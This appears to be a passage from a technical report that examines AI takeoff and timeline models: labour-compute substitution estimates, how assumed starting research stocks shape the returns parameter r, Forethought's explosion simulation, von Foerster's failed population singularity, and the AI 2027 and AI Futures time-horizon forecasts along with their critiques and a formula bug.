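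Whitfill and Wu found the same reversal in every robustness test they tried. They don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result. In an earlier online write-up, they leaned towards the near-frontier experiments version, but noted that this test isn't conclusive if both versions are wrong.

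A test of extreme cases, which is not in the paper, counts against both estimates. If ρ = 0.61 and the shares are equal, a company with no research compute would still make progress at about a third of today's rate, which is hard to believe in a field that depends on experiments. If σ = 0, an unlimited number of far more capable researchers would add nothing, yet companies compete fiercely for slightly better ones. The true value probably lies between the two estimates, but that range includes both values that lead to an intelligence explosion and values at which progress fizzles out.

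The choice of version depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer for a decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This suggests that progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments with models of a given capability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms make the frontier run more capable by the same proportion.

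Whitfill worked through a case in which research improves both labour and experimental compute. He concluded that whether they are complements or substitutes, which ρ determines, matters only if one of them would explode and the other wouldn't.

### How large is compute's share?

Forethought calls the share less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to the share. Putting other people's figures for it into the same formula gives very different ceilings.

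| Basis for the share | Compute's share | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commenter's guesses about Anthropic | 0.29 | 22 | 490 |
| Davidson's assumption | 0.50 | 5.7 | 32 |
| OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 | 0.59 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Kwa's range for METR, lower end | 0.65 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Kwa's range for METR, upper end | 0.88 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The figure for Anthropic comes from a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work, who guessed that doubling the company's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by only 1.18. The figure for OpenAI comes from a press report that the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. We can infer the share from spending only if the company has chosen the cheapest mix of labour and compute, which Whitfill and Wu's method also requires.

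The commenter doubted that companies do this. The guesses imply that companies should spend about 2.5 times as much on labour as on compute, but OpenAI reportedly spent only 0.7 times as much. The guesses may be wrong, wages may understate the cost of hiring because new staff take time to train and manage, or companies may be stockpiling chips for later use. Any of these would make the share uncertain, and the last two would also bias the estimates of σ.

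With Kwa's shares, Davidson's preferred ρ of −0.2 or higher would therefore allow ceilings below the tenfold speed-up that Davidson considers an implausibly low maximum.

### Unlimited compute

Kwa's model for METR combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function. The AI Futures Model instead uses a CES function with a median ρ of −0.15 and a plausible range that includes zero. When Kwa asked why the team hadn't chosen Cobb-Douglas, Lifland answered, as Kwa recalls, that it gives infinitely fast progress when labour is fixed and compute goes to infinity. Lifland finds this implausible.

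Kwa gave two answers. One is that the limit is less absurd than it seems. He thinks developers with infinite compute would need only days to weeks to build superintelligence, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. They might then find algorithms in months that would take humans billions of years to find with today's compute.

The first part of that guess is consistent with a finite ceiling. With ρ = −0.15, the ceiling from unlimited compute is about 100 if labour's share is 0.5, and about 1,100 if the share is 0.35, the top of Kwa's range. If the share is 0.12, the bottom of his range, the ceiling is 1.4 million. So Kwa and Lifland could agree about what unlimited compute would achieve in practice and still disagree about whether the ceiling is finite.

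Kwa also answers that the choice of function hardly affects his results, because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times over the period his model covers. The formula mostly supports this. With equal shares and fixed compute, a tenfold rise in labour speeds up research by a factor of 2.9 at ρ = −0.15 and 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas. For a hundredfold rise, the factors are 6.8 and 10, so the first is about a third lower. For a millionfold rise, the gap is much larger, with factors of 46 and 1,000.

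A developer of the AI Futures Model replied that the ratio does change by more than that in their model, because it allows AI to automate coding completely. Kwa's model never reaches full automation, and the developer agreed that Cobb-Douglas was a reasonable approximation there. The failure at infinity is therefore harmless in Kwa's model, but it would be a serious problem if someone used his function to model what happens after full automation.

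The AI Futures Model also shows that a negative ρ needn't prevent an explosion. Its CES function covers only coding labour and compute, which together determine how fast a company can run experiments. The developers' 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201. Research taste multiplies the function's output, so a shortage of compute doesn't cap its effect. The model can therefore have a taste-only singularity on fixed hardware when ρ is negative, while Whitfill and Wu's condition rules one out for any positive β. Whitfill and Wu treat AI researchers as additional labour, and better judgement, if counted as labour, would also be limited by compute.

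## How much rests on research done before the data begin?

The starting value in the integrated research equation stands for all the research done before the data begin. A wrong value can change whether r comes out above or below 1.

Multiplying both sides of the research equation by βA^(β−1) turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of A^β. The right-hand side becomes βδR^λ, which no longer contains A. Adding up the changes since the first date in the data gives

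A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

Writing A₀^β as βδE expresses the earlier work in the same unit as the later work:

A^β = βδ (E + ∫ R^λ dt)

The earlier stock, E, is the amount of research that would have raised software from zero to A₀ if the same equation had always applied. With λ = 1 and research effort measured relative to its starting value, E is in years, so a stock of 5 equals five years of research at the starting pace.

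Forethought and Tadepalli both read r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If λ = 1, this reading follows from the last equation, but only when cumulative research includes E.

If λ is below 1, the way the total doubles also matters. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and no earlier stock, employing twice as many people for the same period gives λ/β = 1.2 doublings of software. Employing the same people for twice as long gives 1/β = 2 doublings, because working longer doesn't make people duplicate each other's work.

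### One record with three values of r

Greenblatt estimated that software was improving 3.5-fold a year and research effort was growing 2.31-fold a year. If both rates continue for three years and λ = 1, software improves 43-fold, and the research done in those years equals 13.5 years of work at the starting pace. The value of r still depends on how much research had accumulated before the three years began.

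| Earlier stock (years of initial effort) | Growth in cumulative research | r | Software growth the equation gives for years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69-fold | 0.9 | 6.9×, 2.7×, 2.3× |
| 1.2 | 12-fold | 1.5 | 3.5×, 3.5×, 3.5× |
| 5 | 3.7-fold | 2.9 | 2.2×, 3.5×, 5.6× |

The smaller the earlier stock, the more times cumulative research doubled, and the less each doubling achieved. With a large stock, it doubled less than twice. The conclusion reverses at a stock of about 0.3 years. If hardware is fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.6, as in Greenblatt's estimate, the three values of r fall to 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7, and the conclusion reverses at 1.6 years.

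Ignoring earlier research also amounts to choosing a value for E, since it sets E to zero. An analyst who does this and compares the end of year one with the end of year three finds that cumulative research grew 8.6-fold while software grew 12-fold, which gives r = 1.2 instead of 1.5.

All three rows fit the first and last observations exactly, so we have to use the yearly figures to choose between them. If software really grew 3.5-fold in each of the three years, only the middle row fits.

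### Why growth rates help

When research effort has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, g and λ determine the earlier stock of research, which equals 1/(λg) years of current effort. At 2.31-fold a year, g is 0.84, so with λ = 1 all earlier research adds up to 1.2 years at the current pace. The total is small because each year's research was less than half of the next year's. The stock equals 1.2 years of current effort on every date, so cumulative research grows exactly as fast as current effort. This makes r the ratio of growth rates from Deep's corrected test, and the start date of the dataset no longer matters.

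Forethought defines r in terms of cumulative research but measures it by how many times software has doubled for each doubling of the number of researchers. The two methods give the same value if growth has been steady.

The ratio is too high when software growth has been slowing down and too low when it has been speeding up. In the table, dividing average growth rates gives 1.5 in every row, although the true value is 0.9 in the first row and 2.9 in the last.

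The research equation also determines how long such a bias lasts. Once research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software approaches its own steady value. Near that value, the remaining gap halves every 0.69/(λg) years, which is ten months in the example. The halving takes longer when effort grows slowly or λ is small, because old research then makes up more of the total.

In computer chess, the gap takes years to close. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024, and measured research effort by the number of batches of test games its developers ran each day. Effort grew by 23% a year and software efficiency by 55%, so the ratio of software growth to effort growth is 2.4. Fitting the whole record gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With those values, the gap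 halves only about every eight years, and the record is 11 years long. As an estimate of r, the ratio of growth rates was almost three times too high, and it was above 1 while the fitted value is below 1.

The two methods nearly agree for the productivity of the US economy, where the ratio is 0.27 and the fitted value is 0.25. Research inputs grew by only 5% a year, so with λ = 1 the gap halves every 13 years, but the record covers 66 years.

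However, if software and research effort both grow at steady exponential rates, the data determine the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. In the US data the two series have a correlation of 0.97, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 yearly observations equivalent to about three for telling the exponents apart. They can't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity.

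### How Erdil and colleagues set the constant

Where data are plentiful, Erdil and colleagues use the change in A^β between two dates, so the measured software level on the first date replaces the earlier stock. They also consider a shortcut: choosing a reference date so early that A^β was negligible compared with its later values, which means the earlier stock hardly matters. But they point out that it is difficult to know which date is early enough without already knowing β. Going back indefinitely doesn't solve the problem either, since few fields have followed the same equation throughout their history.

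They had only one rate of software progress each for image recognition, game-playing systems, satisfiability solvers and linear programming, covering periods of four to 21 years. One number can't determine three unknowns, so they used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior (a range of values considered plausible beforehand) and narrows it with the data.

Their prior for g₀, the starting growth rate of software, is centred near the rate that steady growth would produce, which is r times the growth rate of research effort. In this report's notation, E equals 1/(βg₀) years of initial effort, so the prior roughly centres E on its steady-growth value, 1/(λg). They call this choice "quite significant", because slower progress than the prior suggests counts partly as evidence of diminishing returns and so lowers r.

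| Field | Ratio of growth rates | Median estimate of r | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Data efficiency of game-playing systems | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The close agreement for image recognition is weak evidence that growth was steady, because the prior already favors steady growth. This matters for Forethought's estimates of r, which start from image recognition. The percentiles allow for some uncertainty about the starting growth rate, but the data contain almost no information about it.

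Deciding whose research to count raises the same difficulty. Research effort on image recognition could mean papers that use deep learning or all work on computer vision. Erdil and colleagues count the deep learning papers, and note that a narrow measure of a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. The narrow measure treats the older work as if it had contributed nothing, and the faster growth in effort lowers r.

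### A simulation that starts at full automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought needs several starting values of a different kind. It begins when AI takes over all AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. The simulation proceeds in doublings of software:

1. It divides the recent doubling time of software, three months, by an initial speed-up between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling takes 11 days.
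2. It multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) after each doubling. Here r already includes the reduction for fixed compute, and p is λ times labour's exponent in research effort, about 0.3 at the median. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1.
3. It lowers r by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its physical limits. Those limits are 6 to 16 years of progress away.

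Davidson and Houlden draw the inputs at random many times and calculate how much AI progress fits into one year. They measure this progress in years at the 2020 to 2024 pace, which includes progress from larger amounts of compute. They assume that software accounted for half of the progress in that period, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

This unit is easy to misuse. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubles four times a year and accounts for half of total progress, so a year of progress equals eight software doublings. They also equate it with four doublings of effective compute, because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Anyone who converted a limit ten years of progress away into 40 software doublings, instead of 80, would stop the simulation after five years of progress.

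The unit also depends on the reference period. If software progress had been twice as fast in a later period but still made up the same share of total progress, the same explosion would equal half as many years of progress.

Forethought reports a probability of about 60% for at least three years of progress within one year, and about 20% for at least ten. We can see how much of this comes from the initial speed-up if we assume there is no feedback and software keeps its starting speed for the whole year, a comparison Forethought doesn't make. Since software counts for half, a speed-up of 8 then gives four years of progress. Three years of progress requires a speed-up of 6, and ten years requires 20. The probabilities of speed-ups this large follow directly from the range of 2 to 32, which Davidson and Houlden spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

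| Outcome | Forethought's simulation | Constant starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within a year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within a year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same without a feedback loop. This is partly a coincidence, because acceleration in some runs offsets slowing in others. The feedback makes a clear difference to the four-month results, which require speeds well above the starting speed.

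Changing one input at a time shows the same pattern. With a speed-up of 8, r = 1.2, p = 0.3 and limits ten years away, the published steps give 4.3 years of progress in the first year. The next table, also calculated here from those steps, shows the results of setting each input to either end of its range.

| Input | At its lowest value | At its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | 1.1 years | 6.3 years |
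| r at the start (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.0 years | 10 years |
| Distance to limits (6 to 16 years) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |

With r = 3.6, software reaches its limits within the year, and moving those limits from 10 to 16 years away raises the result to almost 16. The distance to the limits therefore matters little for the three-year outcome but a great deal for the ten-year one. Davidson and Houlden call this distance a massive remaining uncertainty and say their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

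The evidence for the initial speed-up is also thin. Forethought surveyed five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would speed up by a factor of 10 when they were asked about the total, and 28 when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A calculation from researchers' views on how much they would slow down with less compute gives 21, and the simulation's production function gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because less capable AI will have found some of the easiest improvements by then.

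The speed-up also depends on which starting point they choose. They acknowledge that full automation could mean anything from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold rise in research labour. If the rise comes equally from more AI researchers and faster ones, their production function gives initial speed-ups of 2.5 and 100 for those two definitions. The choice of definition wouldn't matter if the simulation also covered the period between them. One of their variants does this by starting before full automation and phasing in AI's contribution over five years. In that variant, the probability of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. The variant also starts with a higher r, a median of 1.7 instead of 1.2, because software is further from its limits at the earlier date.

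### The date of a singularity

Without limits on software, the median values in this simulation would lead to a singularity 11 months after the start. An initial speed-up of 2 would delay it to 3.6 years, and a speed-up of 32 would bring it forward to less than three months.

These dates come from the formula already given for the time to a singularity, which follows from the full solution of the research equation when AI does all the research on fixed compute:

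x^(−(λ−β)) = 1 − (λ − β) g₀ t

Here x is A/A₀, and it becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero, at

t\* = 1 / (g₀ (λ − β))

For the simulation, λ must include labour's exponent, so λ − β = 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. The value of g₀ is 22 per year for software that doubles every 11 days.

The difference λ − β is harder to measure than the starting growth rate g₀. It equals λ(1 − 1/r), so even if r were known exactly, the date would still be inversely proportional to λ. Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for λ in image recognition is 0.29 to 6.0. With r and g₀ fixed, the date would vary by a factor of about 20 over that range.

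As λ approaches β, t\* grows without bound. The next table uses λ = 0.6 and a starting growth rate of 1.1 per year and compares the singularity with a large but finite amount of progress.

| β | r | Years to the singularity | Years to a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.55 | 1.09 | 18 | 9.1 |
| 0.59 | 1.02 | 91 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 1 | never | 13 |
| 0.65 | 0.92 | never | 18 |

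Raising β from 0.59 to 0.60 changes the model's forecast from a singularity in 91 years to no singularity at all, but delays a millionfold improvement by less than a year. A model whose r is close to 1 can therefore give a useful date for a finite improvement even though its singularity date is almost meaningless.

### A singularity date that has passed

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a singularity date for the human population in *Science*: Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted about two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that corresponds to

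dN/dt = N²/C

where N is the number of people and C is a constant. The growth rate, N/C, is proportional to population. This is the equation for x with λ − β = 1, so the singularity is always 1 divided by the current growth rate away. At 2% a year, it is 50 years away.

The day itself was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's point that the fit had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the singularity and expected social, biological or ecological limits to curb population growth.

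When the date came, the population was about 8.3 billion, the figure in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The error of five and a half years extends into 2032, but this doesn't make the prediction more plausible, because the error measures only how precisely the data fix the date if the equation is right. It leaves out the possibility that the equation stops applying. Cohen explains the failure by saying that people chose to have fewer children, which the equation didn't allow for.

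The curve described the past reasonably well. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted it with data up to 2023 by plotting 1/N, which should fall in a straight line to zero. He found that it did so from about 1700 to 2000, on a line that reaches zero, the singularity, in 2030. Before 1700, growth was slower than the line implies, and after 2000 the data bend away from it. For 2023, the line implies a population of about 38 billion, but the actual figure was 8.06 billion.

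Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. TechSpot's figure is already higher than that, although Yakovenko's data are slightly lower than the United Nations'. The curve up to 2000 contains little information about where growth will stop, and the same is true of the limits in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

The growth rate showed a problem with the equation much earlier than the population did. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's population projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. But the equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, and *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the actual rate's peak to 1963, at just over 2% a year. By 2020 the actual rate was below 1%, while the equation required about 14%.

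Recalculating the singularity date from the latest growth rate would have exposed the problem, because the date stays the same if the equation holds. The 1963 growth rate implies a singularity before 2013, and the 2020 rate implies one after 2120. Our World in Data puts the current increase at 69 million people a year in a population of 8.3 billion, which implies that the singularity is about 120 years away. Once AI does most of the research on AI software, forecasters could run the same test on that software, using two or three years of growth rates and an estimate of λ − β. If the date keeps moving later, the equation has stopped applying, even if the software level is still close to the forecast.

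## Time-horizon forecasts and their starting values

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timelines forecast behind AI 2027, also contained a finite-time singularity, in the length of tasks that AI can do. It estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extrapolates the growth of the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can do with 80% success. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland 10 years. Both counted working time, at 2,000 hours a year.

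Lifland and Jurkovic put the current doubling time of the time horizon at 4.5 months. METR had measured 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to a shrinking one and 10% to a lengthening one, and Jurkovic's figures were similar. In the shrinking case, they assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

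### From the rule to a curve

Lifland and Jurkovic published the rule in words. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal turned it into an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ [1 − (1 − α)^n] / α

Solving for n and putting it into H = H₀ × 2^n, where H₀ is the starting horizon, gives

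H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1 and T₀ = 4.5 months, the exponent is −6.6. The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/α = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. After that the formula has no meaning. titotal calculated the horizon for 2030 and got a complex number.

This rule is the research equation in another form. Each doubling of H multiplies its growth rate by 1/0.9, so the growth rate is proportional to H^0.15, and the exponent 0.15 corresponds to λη − β. The next table compares the rule with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

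| Months from the start | Horizon under the 10% rule | Horizon with constant doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 years | 160 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

Lifland and Jurkovic stop using the curve once it reaches the horizon they require, so an infinity in the formula doesn't invalidate the forecast. titotal accepts this defence in principle but wants a reason for choosing this curve and this value of α. The original model included no uncertainty in α. Lifland said in a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team picked the value because it seemed roughly reasonable.

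The choice matters a great deal. These are the months needed from a starting time horizon of 15 minutes, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| α | To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The two forecasters' required time horizons differ by a factor of 80. This difference shifts the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months if α = 10%. A larger α makes the forecast look more robust because all large horizons are reached within the same few months before the singularity.

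The data don't determine α either. titotal fitted the same type of curve to METR's measurements and got α = 8.4% and T₀ = 4.6 months, close to the values in the forecast. The fitted curve reaches an infinite horizon after 4.6 years. A second curve, whose exponent is a quadratic function of time, fits about equally well. It also grows faster than an exponential, but it stays finite and gives a horizon of only a few months in 2030. Both curves have three parameters, and METR had 11 data points.

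### A start of 15 nanoseconds

The starting horizon H₀ doesn't appear in T₀/α. titotal points out that even if AI started with a horizon of one nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had already run the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because, in the runs with a constant doubling time, each extra doubling took the full time.

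This looks like a serious failure in a limiting case, because an AI that can manage only 15-nanosecond tasks can't do anything and so shouldn't be four years from being able to do every task.

However, the test changes the starting horizon but leaves the first doubling time at 4.5 months. There are 35.8 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. If the 10% rule held throughout that range, doublings must have taken longer at lower horizons, and the first one from 15 nanoseconds would take 4.5/0.9^35.8 months, or 16 years. The calculation below, which titotal's critique doesn't include, shows the effect.

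| Starting horizon | First doubling | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 15 nanoseconds, first doubling unchanged | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 15 nanoseconds, same law | 16 years | 163 years |

Under the same law, the weaker AI is about 160 years further from the singularity, which is sensible. In the middle row, doublings are as fast at 15 nanoseconds as they are in our world at 15 minutes, so AI's time horizon grows from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes in 44 months and becomes infinite one month later.

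The middle row can also be read as a change of unit, which multiplies every horizon by the same constant and shouldn't affect the date of a singularity. If METR had timed faster workers and recorded every task as half as long, H₀ would halve, but the doubling time would stay at 4.5 months and the date wouldn't change. The formula is therefore correct to leave out H₀ when only the scale changes, but it shouldn't be used with a lower H₀ to represent a less capable AI.

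The error is therefore treating H₀ and T₀ as independent inputs. It is the same mistake as varying λ with δ fixed, or giving Bob's world today's compute share. The test shows that the simulation let users enter combinations that contradict the logic of the 10% rule, but it doesn't refute the rule.

In his published reply, Lifland clarified that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that doubling times are already shrinking, because the arguments for shrinking are stronger at longer horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast now includes this clarification. In May 2025 Lifland added a schedule to the model in which about 25% of runs start with shrinking doubling times, about 10% have lengthening ones, and most of the rest switch from constant to shrinking when the horizon passes a randomly chosen length.

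The starting point matters again if doublings take 4.5 months until the horizon reaches 15 minutes and shrink by 10% each time after that. Starting at 15 nanoseconds then adds 35.8 doublings of 4.5 months, or 13 years. This is much less than 160 years because the earlier doublings in this schedule are still as fast as today's.

titotal finds the delayed switch odd. One of the original arguments for shrinking doublings was that METR's recent data seemed to show them, and a run in which growth is still exponential today can't appeal to that evidence. Such a run has to rely on the conceptual argument, that going from a one-week task to a one-year task requires fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubts this too, since AI has far more examples and tutorials to learn from for short tasks than for long ones.

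The May revisions moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to February 2029. The model's treatment of AI's help with research accounted for 13 months of the change, the schedule for about five, and uncertainty about α for one.

### Running the speed-up formula backwards

Both versions of the forecast assume that AI increasingly speeds up the research that improves AI, so even the runs with "constant" doublings accelerate. In the original version, the speed of algorithmic progress was

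V = m₀ (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

Here p is the progress made since the start, P is the total needed for a superhuman coder, m₀ is the speed-up from AI at the start (about 1.1) and m₁ is the speed-up from a superhuman coder (5.5 for Jurkovic and 8.5 for Lifland). The simulation then averages V with 1, because algorithms account for half of AI progress and the other half comes from growth in compute, which AI doesn't speed up.

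The formula doesn't treat 2025 differently from other years, so titotal applied it to earlier years by making p negative. It implies that AI progress in 2022 ran at about 0.6 of the reference speed, which makes progress in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022. But by Jurkovic's own estimate, chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The mismatch is larger than titotal's comparison suggests. The 0.6 is an average that includes compute at a fixed speed of 1, while Jurkovic's estimate is for algorithmic progress alone. For the average to be 0.6, the algorithmic speed V has to be between 0.2 and 0.3, so the formula implies that algorithmic progress was four or five times as fast in 2025 as in 2022.

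The error comes from how the formula behaves further back in time. As p becomes very negative, V approaches zero, which would mean that researchers without AI make no algorithmic progress, but V should approach 1. titotal calculated that keeping the formula and matching Jurkovic's estimate would require a superhuman coder to speed up research by a factor of only 1.17.

There is a simpler repair. What should grow exponentially is the part of the speed that AI adds:

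V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) [(m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1)]^(p/P)

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note saying they had intended to use this formula, but a bug had left out the subtraction and addition of 1. With Lifland's values, the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. They estimate that the bug made the median about nine months too early. With Jurkovic's values, the corrected formula makes algorithmic progress about 9% faster in 2025 than at the start of 2022, well within the range of 3% to 30%. A few minutes of backcasting would have caught the bug before publication.

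The repair doesn't fix a second problem with the formula. Lifland told AXRP that the team had assumed an AI that doubles the speed of research also doubles the rate of software progress. This assumption ignores that improvements get harder to find. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that speeds up research a millionfold makes almost no progress if algorithms are already close to their limits. The May 2025 revision added diminishing returns, as in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, and that change produced the 13 months.

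### The doubling-difficulty factor

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast, makes the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of the date. One reason is that spending on chips and hiring can't keep growing at the present pace for long, and a trend plotted against dates would ignore the slowdown. The model replaces α with a "doubling difficulty growth factor". If this factor is 0.9, each doubling of the horizon takes 90% as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before.

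By the same algebra, if the first doubling takes d orders of magnitude of effective compute and each later doubling takes g times as many as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after d/(1 − g) orders of magnitude. The singularity now occurs at a particular level of effective compute, so its date depends on how fast companies reach that level.

Lifland estimates that automated coding requires a time horizon of about 125 years. The next table shows how much effective compute it takes to reach that horizon from one hour. It is a rough illustration, not output from the AI Futures Model, and assumes that the first doubling of the horizon takes 0.66 orders of magnitude of effective compute. That figure follows from an estimate in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025).

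| Factor | Orders of magnitude to 125 years | Orders of magnitude to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | never |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Moving the factor from 0.9 to 1 doubles the distance. It more than doubles the time, because the second half of the distance is covered in the 2030s, when compute grows more slowly in the model. This explains why the forecast shifts from 2028 to 2049, a sensitivity that Kwa objected to in his note for METR.

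With the factor at 1, the date also depends heavily on the other inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Kwa that a factor of 1 gives automated coding in 2035 with his own settings. A forum user got 2042 using the public version of the model. Without a singularity to narrow the range of dates, disagreements about the required horizon again shift the forecast by years.

Lifland now gives about a 90% probability to shrinking doubling times, up from 45% in the original forecast. He told AXRP that he chose the shrinkage factor by first writing down how hard various jumps between horizons seemed, without looking at what they implied for the factor, and then finding the value that matched them best. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, though he feels conflicted about this because his belief that the horizon will eventually become infinite doesn't rest on those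 data. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with different intuitions could legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland agreed that this is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend they can agree on.

He argues that the horizon will become infinite because AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Its success rate will then be high however long the task is, so no finite horizon will describe it. If the horizon has to reach infinity, an exponential trend can't hold forever.

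A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI doesn't need an infinite time horizon to be superhuman. Nobody does much more than ten years of uninterrupted software engineering in a career, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon is already beyond any individual, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially to 100 and then 1,000 years. Chess programs similarly have finite ratings even though they are far better than people.

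Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which people and AI both achieve more the longer they work on a task. AI starts ahead because it knows more, but people improve faster. The horizon is the time the human takes to catch up. If AI starts 20 points ahead and gains 5 points an hour while the human gains 10, the human catches up after 4 hours. If AI gains 9 points an hour, it takes 20 hours, and at 9.9 it takes 200. At 10 the human never catches up, so the horizon is infinite even though the AI's lead and rate of gain are both finite.

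The toy model shows that an infinite horizon needn't be absurd, but it gives little support to any particular factor. If AI's hourly gain rises in a straight line until it passes the human's, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the one before, not 90% as long. If AI instead closes half of the remaining gap every year, it never catches up, and the horizon doubles once a year forever. The disagreement is over whether AI overtakes people at making steady progress on long tasks or only approaches them. Kokotajlo accepted that an exponential with a lower required horizon is reasonable and noted that users can choose it by setting the factor to 1.

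The forecasters' dates have moved earlier since the model came out. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Lifland's median had been mid-2032 in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, where he added about a year and a half to the model's output to allow for unknown errors in the model and for data shortages. The AI Futures Project gives the present doubling time as 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, which accounts for part of the difference between their forecasts. A later update in 2026 shortened the project's timelines slightly further.

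### Deriving the curve instead of choosing it

Whitfill and colleagues don't choose a shape for the curve. They assume only that the horizon is some smooth function of effective compute. A little calculus then gives

growth rate of horizon = ε × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithms)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. For algorithms they use the research equation with compute for experiments as the only input, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Both sides of the equation can be constant only if ε is constant too, which means that the horizon is a power of effective compute. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

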